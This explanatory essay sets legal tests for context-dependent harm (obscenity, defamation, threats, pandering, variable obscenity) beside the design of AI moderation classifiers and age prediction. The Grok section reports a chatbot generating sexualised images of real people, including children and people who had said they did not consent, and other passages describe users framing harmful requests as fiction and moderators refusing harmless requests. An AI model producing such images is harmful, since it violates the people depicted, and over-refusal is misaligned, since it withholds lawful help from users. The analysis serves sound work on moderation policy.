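# How Law Judges Harm That Exists Only in Context, and What AI Moderation Can Learn

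## When the same material is harmless in one setting and unlawful in another

Some words and pictures are harmless on their own but unlawful in a particular setting. A photograph of the actor Jose Solano, shirtless in the red lifeguard trunks he wore on *Baywatch*, is an ordinary publicity picture. In January 1999 *Playgirl*, a magazine that typically prints nude photographs of men, ran such a picture on its cover among headlines advertising young stars "exposed" and "12 Sizzling Centerfolds". Solano had not posed for the magazine and did not appear nude in it. He sued, and in *Solano v. Playgirl Inc* (2002) the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the case to trial because a jury could reasonably take the cover to mean that he had posed nude.

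Courts have dealt for well over a century with cases in which innocuous material becomes obscene, defamatory or threatening because of its presentation, its audience, the words around it, the speaker's state of mind or repetition. People who moderate AI systems face a related problem, since a chatbot can produce a sentence that is harmless by itself but harmful as an answer to a particular question. The courts' tests are an obvious source of criteria, but judges made them for trials, with witnesses and months of preparation, and it is far from clear how many would work for AI moderation.

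### Harm that depends on the setting

Harm exists only in context when the material would harm nobody in an ordinary setting, but something already present in its actual setting when the speaker communicates it makes it harmful. A content-only test, which ignores the setting, cannot handle such cases, however well designed. It must give the same answer whenever it is shown the same photograph, so it either wrongly allows the magazine cover or wrongly prohibits the publicity picture.

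Other material is harmful in any setting. Working instructions for producing a nerve agent are dangerous under any headline and with almost any reader, so a test that considers only content works well for them.

People also confuse context-only harm with the later misuse of something harmless, as when a burglar buys an accurate street map. The Supreme Court separated the two in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), a case about *Fanny Hill*, John Cleland's erotic novel of about 1750. The Massachusetts courts had declared the book itself obscene, without any evidence of how its publisher advertised or sold it. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Brennan, writing for three of the justices, said that proof that a seller had exploited the book purely for its sexual appeal might justify the opposite result in another case. But the "mere risk" that a seller might someday do this did not make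 the book obscene regardless of who sold it.

The law therefore judges material by its actual setting rather than by imagined future uses. This distinction can be harder to draw with AI systems, because users sometimes state their plans. If someone asks a chatbot for a street map and mentions a burglary they are planning for Friday, the intended misuse is already part of the setting.

### Obscenity, defamation and threats

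The First Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees free speech but leaves a few kinds unprotected, including obscenity, defamation and true threats. The setting affects how the law judges each of these in a different way.

For obscenity, US courts apply the test in the Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), which remains the guide in this field according to MTSU's *Miller v. California*, an article from Middle Tennessee State University. A work is obscene only if it meets all of these conditions:

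1. The average person, judging by the community's present standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, which California's statute at the time glossed as a shameful or morbid one.
2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

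The defendant in Miller v. California had mailed unrequested brochures for sexually explicit books and a film to a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope. The justices stressed that he had thrust the material on unwilling recipients, but none of the three conditions in their obscenity test mentions recipients or advertising. The parts of the setting that count under the test are the community and the rest of the work. For example, the justices noted that medical books need graphic illustrations of anatomy, and a juror must judge such a picture as part of its book.

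Defamation law protects reputation. Lyrissa Lidsky and Robert Post are the law professors drafting a new edition of the Restatement of Torts, the summary of US tort law that judges often consult, for the American Law Institute (ALI). In The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight*, they explain that a defamatory statement must be factual, verifiable and false, identify the person who sues, and damage that person's reputation. It must also reach someone else. Lidsky gives the example of a caller who tells a person that he is a criminal. The call may well distress him, but nobody else thinks less of him. The same words sent to his employer could be defamatory.

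In *Butters v. National Academy of Sciences* the federal appeals court in Washington gave the elements in their formal version, under District of Columbia law. The plaintiff must allege:

- a false and defamatory statement about the plaintiff;
- publication to a third party without privilege, that is, without a legal right to say it;
- fault amounting at least to negligence;
- either a statement on which the law allows a suit without "special harm" (out-of-pocket loss), or proof that it caused such harm.

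The last element, special harm, may be dropped. Lidsky and Post's draft text, which appears in The ALI Adviser's *Why Unify Libel and Slander*, removes the requirement and merges libel and slander, the old names for written and spoken defamation. The institute's members voted in 2026 to approve the draft, subject to amendments, according to ALI's *Torts*.

A true threat is a serious expression conveying that the speaker means to "commit an act of unlawful violence", a definition Justice Elena Kagan repeated in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). The word "true" excludes jokes and exaggeration. Kagan's example of exaggeration is "I am going to kill you for showing up late", which is harmless between friends. Whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, but to convict, the state must also prove that the speaker was at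 least reckless.

In each of these fields, the judge and jury decide different questions. *CV1607 Definition* (2022), a draft model jury instruction from the Utah Courts, explains the division unusually clearly for defamation. The judge decides whether a statement is capable of a defamatory meaning, and if it is not, the case ends. If the statement can have both a defamatory and an innocent meaning, the jury decides which one its recipients understood. The judges in Solano's appeal considered only what a jury could find and did not hold anyone liable. For obscenity, the Supreme Court in *Miller* treated prurient appeal and offensiveness as essentially questions of fact for the jury, but appeal judges can review the constitutional issue independently. In *Counterman*, the trial judge ruled that the defendant's messages were true threats before the case went to a jury.

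An automated moderator often uses a single score to cover both whether the words could have a harmful meaning and whether this particular user would take them that way.

### What a chatbot adds

A prompt is the text, image or file that a user gives an AI system, and the output is what the system returns. An exchange is one prompt and its output, judged together. A turn is a single message from either side in a longer conversation. Much moderation relies on classifiers, which are models that label text or images, for example as allowed or not allowed. A false positive occurs when a classifier labels harmless material as harmful.

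Suppose a user asks an AI system which teacher at a particular school the police arrested last week for selling drugs to pupils, and asks for only the name. The system answers "Daniel Marsh". A Daniel Marsh teaches at the school, but the police have not arrested him.

A classifier that receives only the prompt gets an ordinary question about local news that accuses no identifiable person, while one that receives only the output gets a man's two-word name. Both can work as designed and let the exchange through, even though the two messages together communicate to a third party that an innocent man has committed a serious crime. To hold anyone liable, a plaintiff would still have to show fault. Stricter settings do not help much, because to catch this case the prompt classifier would have to block questions about arrests and the output classifier would have to block names.

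The natural remedy is to judge the prompt and output together. Engineers have built classifiers that do this to catch outputs that would "appear benign in isolation" (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). But a single exchange can still leave out necessary context. If the user described the arrest four turns earlier and now asks only "So who was it?", the last prompt and its output do not contain the accusation, even when read together.

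### Four questions for every test

Courts work slowly, which gives them time to gather information. The *Playgirl* issue came out in January 1999, and by the appeal ruling in June 2002, lawyers had questioned the magazine's editors under oath and there had still been no trial. A moderator of AI output may have to decide in under a second, sometimes while the system is still writing its answer, and hears from neither side. A test can therefore be sound law but useless for moderation. Four questions help show which tests might transfer: can a moderator see the facts the test depends on, whose interpretation of the material counts, would two judges agree, and what are the consequences of an error?

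A moderator cannot adjourn to collect evidence, so its judgment depends on what it can see. Some of the messages in *Counterman* were, in the Supreme Court's phrase, "utterly prosaic", such as "Good morning sweetheart", except that they came from a total stranger. A moderator could not learn that from the words alone, just as it could not learn from the exchange about Daniel Marsh that the accusation is false. Sometimes the chatbot also had information that its moderator lacks. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which used a language model to check transcripts of conversations for possible harms, had to remind the model that a chatbot may have drawn on web searches or stored memory missing from the transcript. Without that information, a well-sourced answer can look identical to an invented one.

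*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports experiments in which AI judges received extra information explaining a user's request. This information consistently improved their accuracy on one set of requests but made no significant difference on another. An AI judge may therefore misapply a legal test even when it has the facts the test depends on.

Whose reading of the material counts depends on the field of law. An obscenity juror imagines an average person, neither especially susceptible nor wholly insensitive, and applies local standards; the Supreme Court has said that Maine and Mississippi need not accept what Las Vegas tolerates. Defamation depends on how the people who received the statement understood it, and for mass media the Utah Courts draft suggests telling jurors to check that this understanding was reasonable. For a threat, the recipient's reading counts. An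 AI company has users in places with different standards and may know almost nothing about the one now typing. If it assumes an average reader, it will sometimes miss what a frightened or very young user takes from an answer, but if it assumes the most sensitive reader, it will withhold much that everyone else could use. If its criterion doesn't specify a reader, the choice falls to whoever labelled the classifier's training examples, which is probably the worst way to make it.

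The law tolerates some disagreement over whether the same material is obscene. In *Miller*, the justices accepted that different juries may reach different results on the same material, as a consequence of having juries at all. The justices themselves had not reached a majority on a standard for obscenity since 1957, and the Court had decided thirty-one cases by having each justice apply his own test and reversing the conviction if at least five found the material protected.

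People who label AI exchanges disagree as well. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether the answers in 1,050 prompt-answer pairs complied with a malicious intent. They agreed on 93% of the pairs but scored 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1. The figures differ because most of the pairs were plainly harmless. One annotator marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103, and it follows from the published figures that both marked only 93 of the 171 pairs that at least one of them marked. Whether an answer complied is a fairly simple question, and annotators are likely to disagree more about whether an average person would find it patently offensive. A classifier trained on such labels reproduces the disagreement in its decisions, so users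 with near-identical requests can get different treatment without a jury having deliberated about either request.

Judges take seriously the harm that court errors can do. In *Counterman*, the Supreme Court worried that people will withhold lawful speech because they are unsure what the law allows, fear that the legal system will misjudge them, or cannot afford a legal dispute. A court's mistake can at least be appealed, as happened in Solano's case after he lost in the trial court, whereas a user whose harmless question gets no answer will usually just leave.

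The number of such users depends heavily on what the moderator checks. Mishra and colleagues put 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models. The collections that supplied the prompts had labeled 53% of them "malicious", but only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one model. A filter that followed the labels would have blocked mostly safe exchanges. Part of the gap arises because many prompts were labeled "malicious" for trying to inject instructions into the model rather than for requesting something harmful.

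Scale makes the problem worse, even for a much better filter. If one exchange in a thousand is harmful, a million exchanges will include 1,000 harmful ones. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop 950 harmful exchanges and 9,990 harmless ones.

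## Presentation: how advertising made borderline publications obscene

Ralph Ginzburg, an American publisher, received a five-year prison sentence for mailing three publications. In *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the prosecution would have failed if it had relied on the publications alone. The Court upheld his conviction anyway, by five votes to four, because his advertising stressed the publications' sexual appeal. Lawyers call selling or presenting material in this way "pandering".

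### The magazine, the newsletter and the handbook

*Eros* was an expensive hard-cover magazine about love and sex. The trial judge objected to only four of the 15 articles and photo-essays in the issue before him, but he thought Ginzburg had included the others to "insulate" those four. *Liaison* was a newsletter that came out every two weeks, and even Ginzburg's expert saw no literary merit in it. *The Housewife's Handbook on Selective Promiscuity* was a woman's candid account of her sexual life, with her views on sex education and the laws on adults' private sexual conduct.

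The *Handbook* comes close to a controlled experiment, because two people sold the same text in different ways. Its author printed it privately and sold over 12,000 copies by writing to members of medical and psychiatric associations. Several witnesses had found it useful in their professional work, and the government did not seriously dispute its value there. Ginzburg then bought the rights, advertised the book to the general public by dwelling on its sexual imagery, and mailed more than 5,500 copies. The prosecutor told the sentencing judge that they would not have been in court over the *Handbook* if Ginzburg had sold it only to physicians.

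The Court also relied on the postmarks that Ginzburg's company had wanted. *Eros* applied for mailing privileges at Intercourse and Blue Ball, two Pennsylvania hamlets, plainly for their names. The post offices there were too small to handle the mail, so the company settled for Middlesex, New Jersey, and sent out several million circulars for *Eros* and *Liaison*. In one, the company boasted that *Eros* "takes full advantage of this new freedom of expression". It also included slips in the advertisements promising a refund if Post Office censorship prevented delivery.

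The government conceded that the circulars were not obscene either. The conviction therefore rested on a combination of advertising that was not obscene and publications that the Court assumed were not obscene by themselves.

### What the pandering rule allows

Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, gave several reasons for treating advertising as evidence about a publication. A seller who presents a work as erotic encourages buyers to read it for titillation. A brazen sales pitch also makes the work more offensive to people who dislike such material. Finally, advertising helps a court judge whether the literary or medical value lawyers claim for a work had anything to do with how it was sold.

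The resulting rule is that evidence of pandering can tip a close case towards obscenity. It has some important limits:

- The work must deal with sex throughout, so that it lends itself to this kind of selling. Lurid advertising can't make a cookbook obscene.
- Pandering is evidence that a work is obscene, and not a separate crime.
- The seller's profit counts for nothing.
- A conviction does not necessarily stop other people from selling the same work in a different way.

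The dissenters objected that the Court was punishing a man for selling protected material. Justice John Harlan pointed out that the majority had upheld convictions for mailing obscene matter while assuming that the matter was not, strictly speaking, obscene. He thought a legislature could pass a clearly drafted law against pandering, but that the Court had in effect written one itself and applied it to Ginzburg without a trial on the point. He warned that the same logic would let a prosecutor pursue a bookseller who promoted *Ulysses* for its coarse passages.

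Justice William Douglas thought a book should stand on its own, and he could not imagine any promotion that would make the Song of Solomon less worthy of protection. He also thought the circulars advertised the publications as *not* obscene, because they promised art as well as candor. Justice Hugo Black added that nobody, including Ginzburg, could have known beforehand that what Ginzburg did was a crime.

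Brennan replied that Ginzburg had proclaimed the *Handbook*'s obscenity himself and the trial court could take him at his word. He said the conviction would leave others free to circulate the same works for proper uses. He answered the complaint of surprise by noting that prosecutors had said several times during the trial that how Ginzburg distributed the works mattered.

This explains why advertising is relevant, but it does not fully answer Harlan's objection. If two people sell the same book and only one commits a crime, the advertising is in practice part of the crime, whatever a court calls it. The objection is weaker against an AI company, which can publish its rule in advance and usually does nothing worse to a user than withhold an answer.

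### When the offer itself is the offence

In *Splawn v. California* (1977), the Court let jurors give heavy weight to evidence of pandering. Splawn had sold two reels of sexually explicit film. The trial judge told the jury that a seller's "sole emphasis" on what was sexually provocative could justify finding that the films had no redeeming social importance. The Court upheld the conviction 5–4. The majority reasoned that the instruction concerned only evidence, and that the crime was still selling obscene film.

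Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought that the jurors might have found some value in the films but still convicted Splawn for describing them truthfully. He thought the law should encourage shops to put up "adult" signs, because willing customers can see what is inside and everyone else knows to go elsewhere. Brennan, who had written the *Ginzburg* opinion, joined most of this dissent. The U.S. Supreme Court kept to the majority's approach a year later in *Pinkus v. United States*, when it allowed a jury to consider the "touting descriptions" in a seller's brochures.

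In 2003, Congress made it a crime in itself to offer or ask for child sexual abuse material, and the Court upheld the statute by seven votes to two in *United States v. Williams* (2008). Someone who asks an undercover officer for illegal pictures commits the offence even if the officer has none. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that offers to provide or requests to obtain things that are illegal to possess have no social value, so the First Amendment does not protect them.

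The material the speaker has in mind must still meet the legal definition. The statute does not apply to a defendant who knows that a picture shows a child in a bathtub but wrongly believes that the law counts this as sexually explicit. The lower court had worried about an email headed "Good pics of kids in bed", with a photograph of toddlers asleep in pajamas. The sender might be a proud grandparent, a habitual joker or a child molester. Scalia answered that no reasonable jury could convict on that message without more facts.

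An earlier statute had gone further by prohibiting the possession of material that somebody had pandered as child pornography. A person could face prosecution for having an unobjectionable picture that someone else had misdescribed. The Court struck that provision down in 2002. A moderator should likewise count a description only against the person who gave it, not against everyone who later has the picture.

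For AI moderation, *Williams* has one clear advantage over *Ginzburg*. A moderator can check whether a prompt requests something prohibited before the system produces anything, and that question is more factual than whether an image is obscene. However, *Williams* does not cover a leering request for a lawful picture.

### Requests that claim to be educational or fictional

Some users do the opposite of what Ginzburg did and make a harmful request look respectable by calling it research, teaching material or a scene from a novel. In an aside in *Kois v. Wisconsin* (1972), the Supreme Court said that a quotation from Voltaire on a book's flyleaf "will not constitutionally redeem an otherwise obscene publication", though it ruled for the defendant.

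Kois published the underground newspaper *Kaleidoscope*. One issue reported the arrest of a staff photographer for possessing obscene material, and printed two small pictures of a naked couple embracing, which the article said were similar to those seized. A later issue included a frank "Sex Poem" in a spread of eleven poems. Wisconsin's courts gave Kois two consecutive one-year sentences. The Supreme Court reversed both convictions. It found that the pictures were "rationally related" to a genuine news story, which was not a "mere vehicle" for them. It also found that the poem had some marks of serious art, partly because it appeared among other poems, although the justices suggested that many readers would not think it was good.

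The justices compared the pictures with the article beside them, so they did not need to know whether Kois was a sincere journalist. A moderator can likewise compare an output with the purpose stated in the prompt, which is useful because anyone can falsely claim to be a teacher.

Suppose a user asks for a chapter in which a chemist poisons a rival. The story needs the chemist's nerves, the rival's suspicion and perhaps the smell of the laboratory. If the user keeps asking for exact quantities and temperatures, those details would be just as usable without the chemist, and the novel no more justifies them than a quotation from Voltaire justifies an obscene book. A history teacher who wants a wartime propaganda poster, with notes for pupils on how it persuades people, has a much better case because the notes explain the poster.

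The comparison with obscenity does not hold for information that is dangerous in any setting, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, because literary value does not make it safe.

### Grok and the clothed photograph

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that they needed only a picture and a short instruction, and that the victims included children. She puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

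Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission and Britain's data protection regulator began their own investigations within weeks.

X put some of the responsibility on its users, warning of consequences for "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content", according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). It also said Grok would stop undressing real people where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

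By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported findings that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The most important fact was in the prompt, and Grok did not act on it. In early December 2026, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle contrasts the ban with enforcing the rules Europe already had.

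British law already prohibited sharing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-generated one. Since February 6, 2026, as Ofcom explained, it has also been illegal to create such an image or to request its creation. For the definition, Ofcom refers to section 66D of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Under that section an image is intimate if it shows, or appears to show:

- a person's exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, including when only underwear covers them or when they are visible through wet or transparent clothing;
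- a person doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual;
- a person using the toilet, or in related personal care.

The main US federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, covers realistic AI forgeries as well as real photographs. Its narrower definition of an intimate image essentially requires uncovered genitals, uncovered female nipples, or sexually explicit conduct.

Both definitions work well for an image that strips someone naked but are less helpful with milder outputs. Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague at an office picnic and tells the system to show her in a one-piece swimsuit on a hotel bed, "waiting for me". The output could pass for a page in a holiday catalogue. The American definition does not cover it. The English one might, if a court thought a reasonable person would consider her pose sexual, but that definition depends on what the image shows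 and does not mention the prompt.

The pandering rule handles this example quite well. The picture is a close case, and the instruction decides the outcome. If a professional model had uploaded her own photograph and asked for a swimwear advertisement, the same output would be fine. If the man had asked in the same leering tone for a picture of his colleague in a winter coat at a bus stop, the picture would be allowed under the rule, because nothing in it suits the use he has in mind.

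Consent matters more than sexual purpose, however. Much of the harm in the Grok episode fell on the people in the photographs, whereas *Ginzburg* did not concern an unwilling subject. Undressing someone in an image as a joke can humiliate her as much as doing it for sexual pleasure, and an adult may want a sexual edit of her own picture. A moderator therefore doesn't need evidence of sexual purpose to block a nude image of someone who has not consented. Such evidence helps mainly with images that fall between a holiday snapshot and a nude.

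### Advertisements address buyers, but prompts address a machine

Ginzburg's circulars affected how millions of people saw his publications. A prompt typed in private has no such audience, so it cannot encourage buyers to read the output as erotic or offend a passer-by. Those parts of Brennan's reasoning therefore don't apply, though they become somewhat relevant when a user posts both the prompt and the result, as people could on X.

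Laws about publication have a similar gap. The Online Safety Act covers images from a chatbot mainly when users can share them with each other, when they come from a web search, or when they are pornographic. Ofcom therefore said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Court in *Williams* also described speech that seeks to transfer material "from one person to another", a description that does not obviously include an instruction to a program.

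Brennan's remaining argument, that presentation reveals what the material is for, does apply to prompts. A prompt can even be better evidence than an advertisement, because sellers exaggerate, while a user who wants a particular picture has to describe it well enough to get it. Explicit wording in a prompt is therefore strong evidence of purpose. But a user who expects a refusal will tone the request down, so innocent wording is weak evidence of innocence.

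This affects the first of the four questions, whether a moderator can see the relevant facts. A moderator can always see the prompt, whereas prosecutors in *Ginzburg* had to produce letters to postmasters and testimony from a former *Liaison* writer. But the moderator usually can't tell whether the person in an uploaded photograph is the user or has consented.

The trial judge in *Ginzburg* accepted the seller's own description of the publications, and an AI moderator can likewise accept a user's description of an output as sexual. It should be much more reluctant to accept the user's word that someone else has agreed to appear in the output.

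Judges would often disagree about which images are close cases. Black complained that even after the justices issued fourteen opinions in three obscenity cases that day, nobody could predict what the Court would find obscene. Judges are more likely to agree on whether a user requested a specific prohibited thing. Scalia contrasted that kind of factual question with whether conduct is "annoying" or "indecent", words the Court had found too vague for criminal statutes.

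Wrongly allowing a sexualised picture of a real person can do more harm than wrongly refusing a user an image, because the picture can spread beyond anyone's control. But Stevens's objection in *Splawn* suggests that refusals can also do harm, more slowly. If a moderator penalises frank descriptions, a novelist who says plainly that a scene is erotic will do worse than one who hides it. Users will then learn to be less frank, and their prompts will become less useful as evidence.

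The best safeguard is to follow the order of steps in *Ginzburg*, judging the output first and considering the tone of the prompt only if the output is borderline. A classifier that adds a score for the prompt to a score for the output lacks this safeguard, so a crude enough prompt could make it block a harmless picture. The safeguard also limits what the rule can catch. The rule would not stop the false accusation against Daniel Marsh, the teacher, because a man's name is not a borderline output.

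## Audience: material that is lawful for some people and not for others

In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the sale was illegal because of the customer's age. The case is easily confused with that of Ralph Ginzburg, who went to prison because of how he sold his publications. Ginsberg ran a stationery store and luncheonette in Bellmore, Long Island, where he sold two "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy on each of two days in October 1965. The US Supreme Court accepted that the magazines were not obscene for adults and that he could lawfully have sold them to anyone aged 17 or over, but it upheld his conviction.

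Lawyers call this variable obscenity: the same magazine can be obscene for one group of readers and lawful for another.

### Children, adults and special audiences

New York's statute prohibited selling minors pictures of nudity that were "harmful to minors". To meet that definition, a picture had to appeal mainly to minors' prurient interest in sex, have no redeeming social importance for them, and be patently offensive by the adult community's standards of what suits minors. The test therefore relied on adults' views of what was suitable, even though it considered what appealed to minors.

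The justices required little evidence of harm, only that the legislature's belief in it not be irrational. They thought it "very doubtful" that the legislature's finding about damage to young people's moral development was an accepted scientific fact, and noted that studies had neither proved nor disproved a causal link. Parents could still buy the magazines for their own children, and a seller who got a customer's age wrong had a defense of "honest mistake" if he had made a reasonable attempt to find out.

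Eleven years earlier, in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the US Supreme Court had rejected a much broader way of protecting children. Michigan made it a crime to sell the general public any book that might corrupt the morals of the young. Butler sold one to an adult police officer, and the trial judge fined him $100. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the Court that banning such sales to everyone was "to burn the house to roast the pig", because it left adults with only what was fit for children. Michigan had a separate law against selling such books to minors, and prosecutors had not used it against Butler.

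A state may therefore keep material from children, but not by keeping it from everyone. Somebody has to work out which customers are children.

An audience's sexual interests can matter as well as its age. In *Mishkin v. New York* (1966), a publisher of cheap paperbacks argued that his books about flagellation and fetishism could not be obscene because they disgusted the average person. The US Supreme Court disagreed. It held that if a publisher designs material for a particular sexual group and distributes it mainly to that group, a court considers whether it appeals to the group's members. Much of the evidence came from Mishkin's instructions to his writers, one of whom testified that the sex "had to be very strong" and "clearly spelled out". Justice Potter Stewart dissented, partly because he saw no evidence of how any such group regarded the books.

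Mishkin's instructions resemble a prompt more closely than Ginzburg's circulars do, because Mishkin was telling someone else what to make. But the rule changes only one of the conditions for obscenity. Suppose a shoe fetishist asks an AI system for a photograph of red high heels. The picture may well arouse him, but it shows no sexual conduct, so it does not meet the second condition in *Miller*. A moderator that considered only the appeal to the user would have to block ordinary catalog pictures of shoes.

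### The English test: who is likely to see it?

English law makes the audience part of the definition of obscenity. Under section 1 of the *Obscene Publications Act 1959*, an article is obscene if, taken as a whole, it tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people who are likely, in all the circumstances, to read, see or hear it. This test differs from the everyday meaning of "obscene" because an article can meet it without being filthy, lewd or disgusting, as Ormerod and Laird explain in *Obscene communication and publication offences* (2021).

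The test has produced some odd arguments. In *R v Clayton and Halsey*, the buyers were two police officers, and the appeal court quashed the convictions because there was no evidence that the articles could corrupt the officers. In *DPP v Whyte*, magistrates dismissed charges against booksellers because most of their regular customers were already depraved. A majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this reasoning because the Act also protects an addict from feeding his addiction.

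Prosecutors do not have to find an actual victim. In *R v Perrin*, it was enough that vulnerable people were likely to see the material, according to *R v Stephane Laurent Perrin (2002)*, a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors.

In *R. v GS* (2012), the Court of Appeal decided whether a private online chat between two people counts as publication. The defendant's computer held nine logs of an explicit conversation about child abuse with an unknown person. Both sides in the case accepted that the conversation was fantasy. The trial judge compared it to two people sharing fantasies alone in a room, which he called revolting but not a crime. He ruled that sending material to one person was not an offence unless that person could be expected to pass it on.

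The Court of Appeal reversed his ruling. It held that sending a message to a single person publishes it, even if that person's identity is unknown. The jury must then consider the effect on that recipient, who "might, for example, be a young child". The court allowed a fresh trial, and the defendant changed his plea to guilty, according to The Register (2012).

This reasoning applies quite well to a chatbot's output, which usually has one reader whom the company cannot identify, but poorly to the prompt, which no person receives. *GS* also concerned a man who typed his own messages, so it does not settle whether a company publishes what its system writes at a user's request.

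### *Paxton* and proof of age

A website operator cannot see its visitors, as Ginsberg could see the boy across the counter. Texas passed H.B. 1181 in 2023 to deal with this. It applies to commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must check that visitors are at least 18, using government identification or "transactional data", such as records connected with a job or mortgage. A site that knowingly breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors get access as a result. At least 21 other states have similar laws.

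The pornography industry's trade association and others sued. In the US Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc., et al. v. Paxton* (2025), the justices ruled for Texas by six votes to three. They disagreed mainly about how closely a court should examine such a law. American courts use three levels of scrutiny for laws that affect speech:

| Level | What the law must do | Who applied it to H.B. 1181 |
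|---|---|---|
| Strict | Serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means | The trial court, which blocked the age checks; the dissenting justices would have used it too |
| Intermediate | Advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary | The Supreme Court majority |
| Rational basis | Have some conceivable rational justification | The federal appeals court, which lifted the block |

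Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that the power to keep sexual material from minors includes the power to demand proof of age. He treated the burden on adults as incidental because their right to see material that is obscene only for minors does not include a right to avoid an age check. He also worried that strict scrutiny would endanger the rules that make shops check identification, which nobody had seriously questioned since *Ginsberg*.

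Justice Kagan agreed that protecting children from this material is a compelling interest, and thought the Texas law might well survive strict scrutiny. But she wanted the state to show that it could not protect children equally well with less interference in what adults watch. She did not accept the comparison with showing identification at a club door, because a visitor to a pornographic website has to hand over information connected with his viewing habits, which the operator might sell or lose to hackers. She cited four earlier cases in which the Court had applied strict scrutiny to similar laws. Thomas answered that those laws had been outright bans.

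Neither standard binds an AI company that chooses its own rules, because the First Amendment restricts governments. The Texas law probably does not apply to most general chatbots either, since sexual material is unlikely to make up a third of what they produce. Kagan's approach is still the better guide for a company, which should protect minors without collecting adults' passports if it can.

### One reader of unknown age

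Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an explicit love scene between two adult characters. The scene may be suitable for a 40-year-old but not for a 14-year-old, and both could type the same prompt and receive the same output. Judging the whole exchange doesn't help, because the user's age isn't part of it.

Sometimes the prompt does reveal the audience. A father might ask for a ghost story to read to his six-year-old daughter at bedtime. His account correctly gives his age as 38, but the story could keep her awake. The English test handles this case well because it covers everyone likely to hear the story. A system that checks only the account holder's age would allow the most frightening version.

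Companies also apply the idea to much more than sexual material. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists graphic violence and dangerous viral challenges among the material that ChatGPT restricts for suspected minors, along with sexual, romantic or violent role play. *Ginsberg* gives legal support only for the sexual part of such a list, but there is a good practical case for the rest. For example, a strict diet plan can be reasonable for a healthy adult and harmful to a 13-year-old with an eating disorder.

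### How ChatGPT estimates age, and how often it is wrong

OpenAI began rolling out its age-prediction system in January 2026. The system considers the topics a user discusses, the hours and frequency of use, and the age of the account, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式*, 2026). It can class someone as a teenager even if the account lists an adult's date of birth. In August, OpenAI introduced a restricted version of ChatGPT for every user it could detect was under 18, as Constantin reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

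OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that a prediction may also change, moving an account from the adult version to the teen one. An adult can reverse this by proving their age to Persona, an outside verification company, with a live selfie or an identity document.

The system infers age from behavior instead of requiring proof from everyone, as the law in *Paxton* does. That spares most adults an identity check, but behavior is weaker evidence of age. For example, the system may mistake a teacher for a child if she spends her evenings preparing worksheets for 13-year-olds.

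The main published error rate is from March 2026, when The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would affect about 12 million of them. The figure alarmed people because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic content, though it had postponed this by then.

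Age-prediction systems also misclassify some adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode who thought verifying their age would invade their privacy, but gave no error rate. YouTube's similar system had also wrongly flagged many adults, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026).

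If a hypothetical service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and it misses 12% of the minors, it treats 12,000 of them as adults and correctly restricts the other 88,000. The number of adults it restricts depends on how often it mistakes adults for minors. That error rate is missing, so the table below uses three invented values.

| Adults wrongly classed as minors | Number of adults restricted | Adults as a share of all restricted users |
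|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 34% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 51% |

Even at 5%, a third of the people in teen mode are adults. A novelist among them cannot get help with a violent chapter until she sends a selfie or an identity document to a company she may never have heard of. At the same time, 12,000 minors can get anything the service allows adults, although many will never ask for anything unsuitable. A more cautious system would catch more of those minors, but it would usually restrict more adults too.

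The consequences depend on how much the service changes for a suspected minor. A moderator could sort outputs into those suitable for anyone, those suitable only for adults, and those suitable for nobody. Age would then matter only for the second group, so an adult in teen mode could still get help with a tax return. This would come closer to the principle in *Butler*.

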